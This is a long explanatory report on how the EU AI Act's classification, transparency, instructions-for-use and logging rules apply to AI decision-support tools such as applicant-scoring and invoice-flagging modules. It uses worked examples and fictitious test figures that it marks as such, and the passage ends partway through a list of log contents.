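# Transparency and human oversight requirements for AI systems that support business decisions

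## What is AI decision support in business software, and which rules apply to it?

AI decision support is software in which an AI system produces a score, ranking, flag or suggestion and a person then makes the decision. It is now common in business software. Recruitment packages rank applicants, lending systems estimate the risk of default, and accounting systems flag payments that look wrong. An employee signs off on the result and is free, at least on paper, to disagree. Law and technical standards set two main requirements for such systems. Transparency requires the companies that make and use them to give certain people certain information. Human oversight means that someone must be able to understand the output, question it and overrule it.

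The EU's AI Act of 2024 is the first comprehensive law on AI anywhere, according to the European Commission's *AI Act* overview, and it expressly covers decision support. Under the definitions on the European Commission's *Article 3* page, an AI system infers from its input how to generate outputs "such as predictions, content, recommendations, or decisions", so a product that only makes recommendations can still fall under the Act. The definition covers a model that has learned from past fraud cases which invoices look suspicious, but probably not a hand-written rule that holds every invoice above €10,000, because the rule infers nothing.

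### From showing information to acting by default

AI decision support products differ widely in how much they leave to the user. The simplest only display information, such as an invoice next to the supplier's earlier invoices, and the clerk draws the conclusions. Others add a score, such as the likelihood that the invoice is a duplicate, or also recommend that the clerk hold it. The most automated products hold the invoice automatically unless a clerk objects within a day, so the clerk formally has the last word but may approve the hold simply by not clicking anything.

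These steps are less separate in practice than they appear. A recruiter with 400 applications who opens them in order of score may never reach the bottom half, so the score can determine who gets an interview even when the software makes no recommendation.

Two hypothetical products illustrate the differences. A recruitment module scores each applicant for a job from 0 to 100 based on their application and proposes a shortlist to a recruiter, who decides whom to interview. An accounts module examines invoices from suppliers, all of them companies, and suggests which ones to hold back from payment until someone has checked them, but an accounts clerk decides. The recruitment module affects people looking for work, and Annex III of the AI Act lists recruitment as a high-risk use. High-risk systems are subject to the Act's full duties on documentation, transparency, oversight and accuracy. The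 accounts module affects other firms' cash flow, and nothing in Annex III obviously covers it.

### Who is responsible, and who needs to know what

The AI Act assigns duties by role. A provider is whoever develops an AI system, or has it developed, and markets it or puts it into service under its own name, whether paid or free. A deployer is an organisation that uses an AI system under its authority for professional purposes. For the recruitment module, the provider is the software vendor and the deployer is the employer. One company can be both, because putting a system into service includes supplying it for one's own use. A retailer that builds an applicant-scoring tool for its own hiring therefore has both sets of duties.

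Which rules apply also depends on the system's intended purpose, meaning the use that the provider specifies. The European Commission's text of Article 3 covers uses specified in the instructions for use, the technical documentation, and promotional and sales material. A carelessly worded brochure can therefore widen the purpose a vendor is responsible for.

This report distinguishes between reviewers and overseers within the deployer. A reviewer sees a recommendation and decides the individual case, as the recruiter does with each applicant. An overseer is responsible for monitoring a high-risk system and stepping in when needed. One recruiter may do both jobs in a small firm, while a large firm may have fifty recruiters reviewing applicants and a single analyst in the personnel department who monitors the scores and can switch the module off.

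Both jobs are open to automation bias, the tendency to rely on a machine's output without enough checking. The AI Act mentions this bias by name. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, providers must supply high-risk systems in a form that enables overseers to remain aware of it, "in particular" where the system gives information or recommendations for human decisions, as decision support does. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) examines the legal implications of this explicit mention and treats it as an attempt to "de-bias" human oversight. Awareness does not guarantee better checking, though, since a recruiter can know about automation bias and still follow the score.

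Transparency, for its part, has three audiences:

- The deployer needs to know what the module is for, how accurate it is and where it works badly. The instructions for use, which the provider must supply with a high-risk system, carry most of this.
- The reviewer needs help at the moment of decision: what a score of 71 means, what produced it, and how far to trust it.
- The person affected, here the applicant, needs to know that software scored the application and, under some rules, how the score bore on the outcome.

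A vendor can inform one audience well and the others poorly. An employer may receive a sixty-page manual while the recruiter sees only a number and the applicant is told nothing. The accounts module affects a company, and most rules on informing affected parties protect only people.

### Which rules bind, and how strongly

A vendor's compliance page may list laws, guidelines, standards and pledges, but only some of these are legally binding. The AI Act is an EU regulation, so it binds companies directly in every member state, and authorities can fine those that break it. The EU's data-protection law also applies whenever a system processes personal data, as the recruitment module does.

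The Commission also publishes guidelines on how to apply the Act. They are not legally binding, as the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur notes of the guidelines on the definition of an AI system. A company that ignores them still takes a risk, because *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act in July 2026, requires member states to take the guidelines into account in their rules on penalties and enforcement.

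European standards bodies write harmonised standards at the Commission's request, to turn legal requirements into technical specifications. Companies don't have to follow these standards, but those that do can gain a presumption of conformity, which means their systems are presumed to meet the legal requirements the standards cover.

A management-system standard covers how an organisation sets policy, assigns responsibility, controls risk and improves. ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI, is one such standard. It gives no presumption of conformity with the AI Act because, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ* on AI standards, its goals and definitions do not match the quality management system that the Act requires.

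Voluntary frameworks have the least legal force. The Commission's AI Pact, for example, invites companies to meet the Act's key obligations voluntarily. Codes of practice are also voluntary, and according to the amending regulation, the Act's codes have "limited legal effect" and grant no presumption of conformity. A contract can make any of these voluntary documents binding. If an employer's purchase terms demand ISO/IEC 42001 certification, the vendor owes it to that customer even if the statute does not require it.

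### How a standard comes to carry a presumption of conformity

Since 1985, EU legislation under the New Approach has contained only "essential requirements", while harmonised standards supply the technical details, as the European Ombudsman recounts. Those details matter for the AI Act's rule on human oversight, which requires that people can oversee a high-risk system effectively but does not specify what screen design or how many warnings that takes.

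A standard passes through several stages before it has legal effect. First, the Commission asks the European standards organisations to write it. For AI, the work went to CEN and CENELEC, whose joint committee, JTC 21, includes experts from industry, academia and civil society. Commission officials attend the committee's meetings but do not write the text. After the standards bodies publish the standard, the Commission checks it against the Act. If it reflects the law accurately, the Commission publishes a reference to it in the Official Journal, the EU's gazette. An annex to the standard shows which clause covers which legal requirement.

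That citation creates the presumption, which, in the European Commission's words, "shifts the regulatory burden of proof" to public authorities. If a standard on human oversight were cited in the Official Journal and the recruitment module met it, an authority with doubts would have to show that the module broke the Act's oversight rule. Without such a standard, the vendor has to argue from the wording of the Act that its design is good enough.

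*Article 40* on artificialintelligenceact.eu limits the presumption of conformity to the extent that the standard covers the requirement in question. The presumption also applies to the AI system, so an employer that buys a module meeting a standard is not presumed to meet its own duties as a deployer.

One standard, EN 18286:2026, had completed all these stages by late October 2026. It covers the quality management system that Article 17 of the Act requires of providers of high-risk systems. Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* dates its adoption to 12 July 2026 and its citation in the Official Journal to 14 October. The standards bodies themselves, in CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026), present it as a clearer way to demonstrate conformity with Article 17. A lawyer could argue about how much the citation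 adds, because Article 40(1) ties the presumption of conformity for high-risk systems to the requirements in Section 2 of the relevant chapter, and Article 17 is not in that section. The citation does not settle anything about transparency or human oversight, which are both among the ten areas in the Commission's request but did not yet have a cited standard.

As a fallback, the Commission may write common specifications itself. According to the European Commission's *Article 41* page, these carry the same presumption as standards. A missed deadline for standards is one of the grounds for writing them, but the Commission may act only if it expects no suitable standard to be cited within a reasonable period. Common specifications also put more pressure on providers than standards do, because a provider that departs from them must justify its own solution as at least equivalent.

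### Why the main duties do not apply yet

The high-risk duties were due to apply to Annex III systems from 2 August 2026, but the standards were far from ready. The Commission requested them in May 2023 and, according to a Council of the EU timeline, set a deadline of April 2025, which CEN and CENELEC missed. The Commission updated the request in June 2025 and moved the deadline to August, but they missed that too, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) timeline, which its research service last updated in October 2026.

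In October 2025 the standards bodies adopted what they called exceptional measures, set out in CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards*. A small group of experts would finish six of the most delayed drafts, with the aim of making the standards available by the last quarter of 2026. If the public consultation on a draft went well, the bodies would save months by skipping the formal vote and leaving any comments for the next version, which disadvantages the people who comment. The drafting process matters more than usual when standards can shift a burden of proof, and this one has drawn official criticism. The European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026), a notice of 27 November, records a request to the Commission for more openness.

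The European Union's lawmakers attributed the postponement to late standards, late guidance and the slow creation of national authorities. They also judged that keeping the old date would raise compliance costs too much. The case for delay is reasonable but not overwhelming, since providers may comply without any standard. The new dates are fixed, so the duties will apply even if the remaining standards are late again.

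The amending regulation entered into force on 27 July 2026 and leaves the following timetable.

| Date | What applies from then |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | General provisions, including the duty on AI literacy, and the first eight prohibitions |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for general-purpose AI models, and most rules on governance and penalties |
| 2 August 2026 | Most other rules, including the transparency duties in Article 50 |
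| 2 December 2026 | New bans on AI-generated intimate imagery without consent and child sexual abuse material; marking of synthetic content by generators already on the market before August 2026 |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk duties for Annex III systems, such as recruitment and credit scoring of individuals |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk duties for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices |

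The delay for Annex III systems is sixteen months and covers both providers' and deployers' duties. The duties themselves have barely changed. The law firm Lewis Silkin (2026) warns businesses against delaying their preparations, because risk management and technical documentation take a long time to prepare.

*EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force*, by the law firm Steptoe, stresses that other obligations already apply and that the amendment did not suspend them. The Act prohibits emotion recognition in workplaces, so an employer could not use a personnel module that rated employees' moods from webcam video. Providers and deployers must take measures to support AI literacy among staff who work with AI systems, although since the July amendment they no longer have to ensure a sufficient level of literacy. Article 50 requires, among other things, that people be told when they are interacting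 with an AI system, which would cover a chatbot that questions applicants for the recruitment module. It applies much less clearly to a bare score on a recruiter's screen, and most of the transparency requirements that matter for decision support are among the high-risk duties that apply from December 2027.

Some systems will avoid those duties for longer. Under the amended Article 111, the Act's rules apply to a high-risk system that was on the market before the relevant date only if its design changes significantly afterwards, although the prohibitions apply regardless. The European Union's lawmakers explain that this depends on the date of the first unit, and that later units of the same type and model get the same grace period as long as the design stays the same. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. A recruitment module that a vendor first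 sells to private employers in early 2027 and then leaves unchanged could therefore stay outside the high-risk regime indefinitely. The language of units and models suits machines better than cloud software. Vendors may update cloud software every few weeks, so whether it keeps the grace period will depend largely on which updates count as significant.

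## Does leaving the decision to a person take a system out of the EU's high-risk class?

No, software that ranks job applicants is a high-risk AI system even if a recruiter reads every application and makes every hiring decision. Article 6(2) of the AI Act classifies a system by its provider's intended use, which does not depend on who makes the final decision. The person's role can matter at a later step, where the provider may argue that the system does too little to justify the full set of duties, but this argument usually fails for software that scores people or recommends what to do about them.

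None of the high-risk duties apply to the provider or deployers of a system outside the class. Classification therefore determines a company's compliance burden and costs, and sometimes whether it can use a system at all, according to *EU AI Act Commission publishes draft guidelines on identifying high-risk AI systems*, a briefing by the law firm Gowling WLG.

Most of the detail on how to classify a system comes from the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), dated 19 May. The guidelines were due by 2 February, as Bollard, King and colleagues (2026) note in *High Risk AI System Guidance Published*. The Commission then extended the consultation to 23 July and promised a final version by the end of the year, according to Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026*. No final version appears to have come out by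 early December, and the Commission's help desk page for the Act, *General principles for classification of high-risk AI systems*, still refers to a draft, so the guidelines could still change. The European Union's lawmakers left the underlying law, paragraphs 2 to 4 of Article 6, unchanged when they amended the Act in July.

Like the Commission's other guidelines, these will not be binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. National authorities are still likely to follow them, according to Addleshaw Goddard's *EU AI Act draft Commission guidelines classification high-risk AI systems*. Secure Privacy advises companies that depart from the guidelines to keep a file explaining their reasons.

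### What the provider sells the system for

Classification starts with the system's intended purpose, and the provider has to classify the system before it goes on the market. A system has a high-risk purpose if even one of its intended uses is listed, as with a personnel suite that mostly handles payroll but also ranks applicants.

General-purpose assistants are harder to classify because their makers sell them for almost anything. The European Commission would look at everything the provider publishes or signs, including contracts, terms of service, usage policies, instructions and advertising. If these materials present the assistant as useful for any purpose and do not consistently rule out high-risk uses, the Commission considers those uses part of its intended purpose, particularly when they are feasible and reasonably foreseeable. The assistant is then high-risk. A disclaimer does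 not change this if the rest of the marketing contradicts it.

Suppose a vendor's terms forbid customers to use its office assistant for recruitment, but a video on its website shows a manager asking the assistant for the five best CVs in a folder. The Commission's reading is that the video outweighs the terms. The vendor would have to drop the video and state the ban clearly and concretely in all its materials to keep the assistant out of the high-risk class. If an employer then used the assistant to rank applicants despite that ban, the employer could take on the provider's duties.

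The Commission's draft uses foreseeability to decide the purpose of a broadly marketed assistant, which is one of its more contestable parts. The Act has a separate term, "reasonably foreseeable misuse", for uses outside the purpose that the provider specifies, and the Commission acknowledges the distinction. A court could read the purpose more narrowly and hold that a vendor who never mentioned recruitment did not intend the assistant to be used for it.

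### Which business uses are on the list

Annex III covers eight areas, and two of them matter most for business software. Point 4, on work, lists systems for recruiting or selecting people, which includes targeting job advertisements, filtering applications and evaluating candidates. It also lists systems for decisions on the terms of work, promotion and dismissal, for allocating tasks according to a person's behaviour or traits, and for monitoring or evaluating performance. Point 5, on essential services, includes systems for assessing the creditworthiness of individuals and pricing their life and health insurance. A use not on the list stays outside the class unless the Commission adds it through a delegated act, a form of secondary legislation.

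None of these entries requires the software to decide alone. The European Commission writes that human involvement has "no effect on the classification" under Article 6(2), because it cannot change a system's purpose or area of use. Article 14 also requires human oversight of every high-risk system, so having a human reviewer can hardly take a system out of that class.

In several of the Commission's examples, a person formally makes the decision. In one, a tool compares CVs with a job description and labels candidates "high fit" or "low fit", and recruiters can override the label. The tool is high-risk because its scores are a primary input to the recruiters' decisions. In another, software runs background checks and gives each applicant a risk score. The employer's procedure includes human review, but applicants labelled "high risk" may be excluded before anyone opens their file. For decisions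 about existing staff, the Commission also treats a system as high-risk when a manager formally decides but relies significantly on its output.

Whether a system is high-risk can depend more on who receives its output than on who makes the decision. According to the European Commission, a tool that ranks vacancies for a jobseeker is outside point 4 if nobody else sees the ranking, but a tool that ranks jobseekers for an employment agency is inside it. Software that compares a salesperson's results with the company average is also outside if only the salesperson sees the comparison. So is a tool that tells food couriers where demand will be high, provided the platform does not penalise them for ignoring a tip or record who followed it. In each of the excluded cases, the person the output concerns is free to disregard it, which protects that person much more than a recruiter's freedom to disregard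 a score protects an applicant.

### What the four exemptions allow

A system with a use on the high-risk list can still be exempt from the high-risk class under Article 6(3). The exemption is for systems that pose no significant risk of harm, "including by not materially influencing the outcome of decision making", according to the text of the Act reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya. Recital 53, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, describes a system without material influence as one that has no impact on the substance of a decision, and thereby on its outcome, "whether human or automated". The test therefore also covers decisions made by people. For example, a score that changes which applicants a recruiter invites has influenced the outcome, even though the recruiter sent the invitations.

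The Act turns this idea into four conditions, and a system needs to meet only one. The European Commission explains them as follows.

- **A narrow procedural task.** The system may convert files, sort documents into fixed categories or detect duplicates. It may sort school applications by the grade applied for. It may not score or rank the material, or label it "useful" or "less useful", because these are value judgements that affect the assessment.
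- **Improving the result of a completed human activity.** A writing assistant may polish a manager's finished promotion report and flag possibly biased wording. If it proposes a substantially different result, it is no longer improving the manager's work.
- **Detecting patterns in past decisions.** Software may check whether a decision fits earlier ones, as when it looks for anomalies in a teacher's grading. People must have completed the original assessment, and the system's findings may change it only after proper human review.
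- **A preparatory task.** Indexing, searching and linking files qualify, and so does showing an official the legal provisions relevant to a benefits claim. A specific recommendation or evaluation of the case does not.

The last condition prevents vendors of decision support from arguing that every recommendation merely prepares a human decision. The Commission accepts general background information as preparation, but it considers that a recommendation on the individual case plays "a decisive role". That phrase is strong for a suggestion a reviewer may reject, and it fits Recital 53 better if "decisive" means able to affect the outcome rather than settling it.

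Small differences in design can therefore change the class. If a recruiter lists the tasks and qualifications for a job and an AI system only writes the description, the system performs a narrow procedural task. If the system chooses the required qualifications itself, the European Commission considers it high-risk, because the qualifications affect who can get the job.

According to the Commission, the conditions are exhaustive, and providers must read them narrowly because they are exceptions to rules that protect fundamental rights. None of them takes a system out of the high-risk class simply because it is accurate or harmless.

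This is also the step where the human role can count. A provider may cite what people do before and after the system runs as evidence that the system's task is procedural, preparatory or a refinement of finished work. But the European Commission warns that simply requiring human involvement is not enough.

Its examples on public benefits are fairly generous. Software that summarises medical reports for a case handler is exempt because the handler must review the relevant information in the reports before deciding. Software that summarises a conversation with a claimant is exempt as long as the handler took part and can check the summary. But a summary can leave out an important symptom, and a busy handler may read nothing else. The first exemption in particular depends on handlers reviewing the reports, which the provider can only partly control.

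### When profiling removes the exemption

A listed system that profiles people remains high-risk even if it meets one of the four conditions. Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) definition, which the AI Act adopts, profiling is automated processing of personal data to evaluate aspects of a person, such as performance at work, economic situation, reliability or behaviour. AI systems always process data automatically, so according to the European Commission, providers need to check only whether the input includes personal data and whether the purpose is to evaluate something about a person.

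Handling personal data does not by itself amount to profiling. A tool that sorts people by age or height does not necessarily profile them, because it may draw no conclusion about them. Software that scores the risk of imported goods from container numbers and routes does not profile anyone, even though it uses information about the companies involved.

The person profiled does not have to be the person the decision is about. The Commission describes a system that compares ongoing recruitment with a company's past decisions to find inconsistencies. Such a system could fall under the exemption for detecting patterns, but this one also evaluates the personal characteristics of the recruiters who conduct the interviews, so it profiles them and loses the exemption. In another of the Commission's examples, a similar audit tool keeps the exemption because it works on anonymised records of completed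 decisions and does not assess recruiters or applicants as individuals.

### Products built from modules or agents

Vendors often build business software from parts that may each look harmless. A recruitment product might use one AI agent (software that carries out tasks with some independence) to extract qualifications from CVs, another to match those qualifications to the job, and a third to write a shortlist. Considered alone, the extraction agent might perform a narrow procedural task.

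The European Commission would treat several AI systems as one high-risk system if they jointly serve a listed use and their combined output materially influences a decision about an individual. A module that would be exempt on its own then loses its exemption. The Commission expressly extends this to agents that coordinate through linked actions, and says it does so to prevent circumvention by design.

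A component can stay outside the high-risk class if it is genuinely separable and does not feed or structure outputs that influence the case. This suggests that the direction of data flow will often matter. An interview scheduler that receives the names of invited applicants contributes nothing to their selection, and the Commission exempts a purely logistical scheduler. The extraction agent, however, passes its output to the matching agent. If it misses a qualification, the matching agent scores the applicant lower, so the vendor can hardly present it as separate. The Commission does exempt a tool that only organises the contents of CVs in a database for recruiters to search, so the same extraction software could be exempt in one product and part of a high-risk system in another.

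### Six products classified

The table shows how these rules apply to six products. In each case, a person makes any final decision.

| Product | Class | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Recruitment module that scores applicants and proposes a shortlist | High-risk | Evaluates candidates (point 4); profiling rules out an exemption |
| Accounts module that suggests which company invoices to hold | Not high-risk | Annex III does not list checking invoices |
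| Detector of duplicate job applications | Exempt | Used in recruitment, but performs a narrow procedural task |
| Credit assessment of a company | Not high-risk | Point 5 covers the creditworthiness of natural persons only |
| Credit score of an individual applying for a mortgage | High-risk | Listed in point 5; profiling rules out an exemption |
| Chatbot that explains the leave policy to staff | Not high-risk | Gives information and does not affect anyone's terms of work |

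The recruitment module is the clearest case. The European Commission describes a nearly identical system, which scores applicants' answers and produces a ranking that determines who gets an interview, and finds that no exemption applies. The vendor could not gain an exemption by removing the shortlist and keeping only the score, because scoring is a form of evaluation.

The accounts module could become high-risk if the vendor added a report showing managers how often each clerk approves a suspicious invoice. The module would then evaluate workers' performance, which point 4 covers. The Commission excludes systems that serve only to protect company assets and some that alert only the worker to possible errors, but this report would fit neither exclusion. The module would also be harder to classify if it recommended withholding freelancers' pay, because the Commission counts pay among the terms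 of work and extends point 4 to self-employed people whose situation is comparable to that of workers.

The duplicate detector has support in the Act, because Recital 53 names duplicate detection as an example of a narrow procedural task. In an example about visa files, the European Commission says that software may mark exact duplicates but may not hide documents or rank them based on an evaluation. A detector that marks two identical applications should therefore be safe, but one that chooses which of two different versions the recruiter sees would be harder to defend.

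The table simplifies the treatment of company credit. The European Commission excludes from the high-risk class systems that assess companies from their balance sheets and financial statements, provided they are not meant to evaluate individuals' personal finances. It also excludes the assessment of an owner who backs a company loan, because the company is the main beneficiary. That is hard to reconcile with the first exclusion's condition when the lender examines the owner's savings and debts. Sole traders are natural persons, but the Commission would also exclude a system that scores a small unincorporated business from business data alone. A vendor whose product mixes business and household finances should not rely on these exclusions.

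A system that assesses individuals' credit does not leave the high-risk class because a bank employee approves the mortgage, or because a credit agency produces the score and someone else uses it. But the European Commission limits point 5 to credit that it considers essential. This includes ordinary loans, mortgages and credit-card limits, but not premium credit cards or special loans for leisure or travel. To be excluded on this basis, a provider has to show that its system serves only non-essential credit. Point 5 also excludes systems whose main purpose is to detect financial fraud, even if a lender later uses their output in a credit assessment.

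The leave chatbot resembles an onboarding assistant that the European Commission places outside recruitment because it only answers new employees' questions about company policies and training. A chatbot that assessed leave requests would be different, because the Commission counts denying a leave request as a decision affecting the terms of work. That chatbot would still fall under point 4 if a manager formally refused the leave but relied significantly on its recommendation. Vendors may add such a function in a routine update, so an employer that checked the class when it bought the chatbot would need to check again after the update.

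### How a provider claims an exemption

Providers decide for themselves whether an exemption applies, and need nobody's approval in advance. Under Article 6(4) they must document their assessment before they market the system or put it into service, and they must register the system in a public EU database. The European Commission expects the document to cover four matters:

- the system's intended purpose
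- why the system falls under Annex III in the first place
- which of the four conditions it meets, and why
- why it does not profile people

The vendor of the duplicate detector might need a page or two to explain that the software compares applications only to find copies, and that it does not assess applicants or remove anyone from the recruiter's list.

The European Union's lawmakers kept both duties when they amended the Act in July 2026. They described registration as crucial for market surveillance and public accountability, but removed two items from the information required. The assessment does not go into the database, so an applicant who wants to know why a recruitment tool is exempt will not necessarily find the full reasoning there. National authorities can request the assessment.

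The duty to document starts in December 2027, along with the other high-risk duties for Annex III systems. The amendment did not postpone the registration rule, which is in a different part of the Act. But the rule seems to have little practical effect before December 2027, because a provider can register a system as exempt only after concluding that Article 6(3) exempts it.

Authorities can check a provider's classification afterwards. According to the European Commission, they may evaluate the system, order the provider to bring it into line with the high-risk requirements, and impose penalties if the provider misclassified it to avoid those requirements. National authorities usually do this, but the amended Act makes the Commission's AI Office responsible when the same company or group develops both a general-purpose model and the system built on it. For example, an AI assistant for office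 work that a company builds on its own general-purpose model would generally come under the AI Office. The Commission also encourages deployers to look up claimed exemptions in the database before they buy a system.

### Is the class too broad, or too easy to escape?

Industry could object that this reading leaves almost no exemptions for decision support. If a score never counts as procedural and a recommendation never counts as preparatory, a provider of such a product has no argument for an exemption once its use is on the high-risk list. A vendor might add that a simple tool for sorting documents by usefulness would need the same paperwork as one that rejects applicants.

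The European Commission responds that the list of high-risk uses is narrow. Most AI systems in the eight areas fall outside it, and everyday management decisions, such as allocating desks or setting lunch breaks within a shift, are not significant enough to qualify. High-risk systems also remain legal, provided their providers show that they work as intended and that someone has assessed and reduced the risks. Strict guidance benefits companies too. *EU Publishes Draft Guidelines on Classification of High-Risk AI Systems*, a briefing by the law firm William Fry, calls the draft the rigorous guidance that industry had been asking for.

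The objection is also weaker for the most common products. Even if the Court of Justice rejected the Commission's view of scores and recommendations, software that evaluates applicants or borrowers from their personal data would still be profiling them, and the Act denies an exemption to systems that profile people. The Commission's narrow reading of the exemption matters mainly for systems that judge documents or cases without evaluating a person. Industry has a better argument about general-purpose assistants, where the Commission may treat a use as intended because the provider failed to exclude it.

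From a civil-society point of view, self-assessment is the weak spot, because the company that decides whether the exemption applies also saves money if it does. The Commission relies on written reasons, registration, later inspection and fines to keep providers honest. These safeguards should discourage a vendor from registering an applicant-ranking tool as a "narrow procedural task", because competitors, customers and authorities could see the entry.

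The duties to document and register are much less effective against a provider that never claims an exemption, because they cover systems that fall under Annex III and meet one of the four conditions. A vendor that describes its ranking tool as "talent analytics", and concludes that recruitment is not its intended purpose, registers nothing. The Commission's rule that all of a provider's materials count makes that position difficult to defend once an authority examines it, but the authority would have no reason to look based on the database. It would have to find the product through its own market checks or a complaint.

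## What must the supplier tell the business that uses the system?

Under Article 13 of the AI Act, the provider of a high-risk system must supply instructions that explain what the system is for, how well it works, where it fails and how to oversee it. The provider must also design the system so that deployers can interpret the output and use it appropriately. Under Article 12, the system must be able to record its operation automatically. For Annex III systems, these rules apply from December 2027. The accounts module is not high-risk, so a company that wants error rates for it has to ask for them in the contract.

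### What the instructions for use must contain

According to the European Commission's *Article 13* page, instructions for use must be "concise, complete, correct and clear" and comprehensible to deployers. Conciseness and completeness conflict in practice, but a vendor can provide both by putting what a recruiter needs on the first two pages and the test reports in an annex.

The table lists the minimum content, with examples for the recruitment module.

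| Required content | Example |
|---|---|
| Name and contact details of the provider and any authorised representative | The vendor's address and support line |
| Intended purpose | Ranking applicants for office jobs, for a recruiter who decides whom to interview |
| Accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, including the metrics and anything that may change the expected levels | Error rates at the shortlist threshold, and the effect of badly scanned CVs |
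| Circumstances in which intended use or foreseeable misuse may create risks to health, safety or fundamental rights | Recruiters read only the shortlist, so nobody notices a suitable applicant below it |
| Where applicable, the system's ability to provide information that helps explain its output | A display of the job requirements that the module found in the CV |
| Where applicable, information that helps deployers interpret and use the output | The meaning of a score of 70 |
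| When appropriate, performance for particular people or groups | Error rates for applicants with career breaks |
| When appropriate, specifications for input data, or relevant facts about training, validation and test data | Accepted languages and file types |
| Any changes that the provider planned at the initial conformity assessment | Model updates within stated error limits |
| Human oversight measures, including technical aids to interpretation | A setting that hides scores until the recruiter has read the CV |
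| Computing resources, expected lifetime, maintenance and updates | Quarterly updates |
| Where relevant, how to collect, store and interpret logs | An export function and a key to the data fields |

A vendor could use the words "when appropriate" to leave out unflattering figures for particular groups. That would be hard to defend for recruitment software, where discrimination is one of the main risks. In *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment*, Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues (2026) suggest that providers compare results across demographic and linguistic groups. Their checklist, developed with an Italian bank, breaks the Act's technical requirements for such systems into 94 items and 488 questions. They have not yet tested it with users, but its length suggests how much evidence a vendor may have to collect.

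Foreseeable misuse isn't limited to deliberate abuse. Recital 65 of the Act includes uses that result from "readily predictable human behaviour", such as a busy recruiter reading only the shortlist. The vendor should therefore warn employers that this may happen, even if its manual tells recruiters to read every application.

### What does it take to "interpret" a score?

The Act does not define "interpret". Article 13 requires enough transparency for providers and deployers to meet their duties, so the deployer needs to understand the output well enough to use and monitor the system properly. The article does not require the provider to share source code or to use a model simple enough for a person to follow every calculation.

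A recruiter who sees a score of 70 needs to know what the score measures and how often it is wrong. The supplier can explain both in the instructions. The recruiter may also want to know why this particular applicant scored 70, which only a function in the product can show. It is unclear whether the Act requires such a function. The instructions must describe the system's ability to help explain its output only "where applicable", which suggests that some high-risk systems may have no such ability. But a recruiter who cannot tell that the module missed a qualification will struggle to use the score appropriately, so a vendor whose product evaluates people takes a risk by providing only a number.

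One common solution is a feature-importance display, which estimates how much each input raised or lowered the score. It might estimate that project management experience added nine points and a missing certificate took away six. *Transparency and Provision of Information*, aai-institute's guide for engineers, links explanation techniques like this to both the general transparency duty and the required information on explaining outputs. The display would help a vendor comply but would not be enough by itself, because the recruiter would still need the error rates to judge how reliable the score is. Many of these techniques also only approximate the model's behaviour, so the vendor should check that adding the certificate to the CV raises the score by about six points.

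A language model can also write reasons for its score, such as "strong leadership experience, but limited knowledge of tax law". This is weaker evidence, because the model generates the reasons as text and they may not match what produced the score. Vendors can test them by ablation, which means removing a piece of information from the CV and scoring it again. Punzi and colleagues list ablation tests as evidence of which CV features affect a score, and the same tests can expose false explanations. If the model gives leadership experience as a reason but the score stays at 70 without it, the explanation is probably wrong.

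Written reasons can still help a recruiter assess an applicant if they point to something the recruiter can check, such as a qualification on page two of the CV, whether or not they describe how the model works. But a vendor that presents untested text as "why this applicant scored 70" would struggle to show that the text enables recruiters to interpret the score. Whether explanations lead to better decisions is a separate question that has to be tested in experiments with users.

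### Sample instructions for the recruitment module

The extract below illustrates the core of the instructions for the recruitment module. The figures are fictitious.

> The provider tested version 4.2 of the module on 4,000 applications for office jobs, all in English or German. A panel of recruiters read the applications without seeing the scores and judged 1,000 applicants suitable for interview. The panel judged 55% of applicants with scores between 68 and 72 suitable. A score of 70 does not mean that the applicant has a 70% chance of doing the job well, or is better than 70% of the other applicants. With the shortlist threshold at 70, the module shortlisted 1,050 applicants, of whom 270 (26%) were unsuitable, and left out 220 of the 1,000 suitable applicants (22%). It left out 54 of the 150 suitable applicants with a career break of over a year (36%), compared with 166 of the other 850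 (20%). The test included too few applicants over 60 to give a reliable figure for them. The business should not reject anyone because of the score alone, compare scores between vacancies, or use them for promotion or dismissal. It should not use the module for manual jobs, for CVs in other languages or for photographs of CVs.

The two error rates are much more useful to the employer than overall accuracy, because one shows how many good applicants the employer will lose and the other how much of recruiters' time the shortlist will waste. The module classified 3,510 of the 4,000 applicants correctly, so the vendor could have reported only that it is 88% accurate. But a module that shortlisted nobody would be 75% accurate on the same data, because three-quarters of the applicants were unsuitable. Article 13 requires the provider to disclose accuracy metrics but does not prescribe which ones.

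These figures also depend on the share of applicants who are suitable, which was a quarter in the test. If another employer received 1,000 applications, only 50 of them suitable, and the module recognised both groups as well as before, it would shortlist 39 suitable applicants and about 86 unsuitable ones. Unsuitable applicants would then make up 69% of the shortlist, compared with 26% in the test. The vendor can foresee such differences between applicant pools, so they belong among the circumstances that may affect accuracy.

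Percentages based on small groups are less certain. With only 150 suitable applicants who had taken a career break, the true share that the module leaves out could plausibly be anywhere from 28% to 44%. The vendor should therefore publish the numbers of people as well as the percentages.

A more basic problem is that the test measures agreement with a panel of recruiters rather than performance in the job. If the panel undervalued people with career breaks, a module with the same bias would look more accurate than it is. Punzi and colleagues want vendors to document how they chose the labels for their test data, who did the labelling and whether those people represented a variety of perspectives. A short version of those answers would help an employer.

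### What must the logs record?

Under Article 12, a high-risk system must allow events to be recorded automatically over its lifetime. The European Commission's *Article 12* page lists three purposes for these logs: to identify situations in which the system may present a risk or undergo a substantial modification, to support the provider's monitoring after sale, and to help deployers monitor the system's operation.

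The Act specifies minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a database. These logs must include the time of each use, the database used, the input that led to a match and the people who verified the result. For other systems, aai-institute's *Record-keeping* advises providers to base their choice of what to log on their risk assessment and the system's intended purpose.

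Suppose an applicant complains in March about a rejection in January, and the vendor updated the module in February. To reconstruct the original recommendation, the employer and vendor would need a record of:

- the date, the vacancy and a reference to the applicant
- the CV and job description as the module read them
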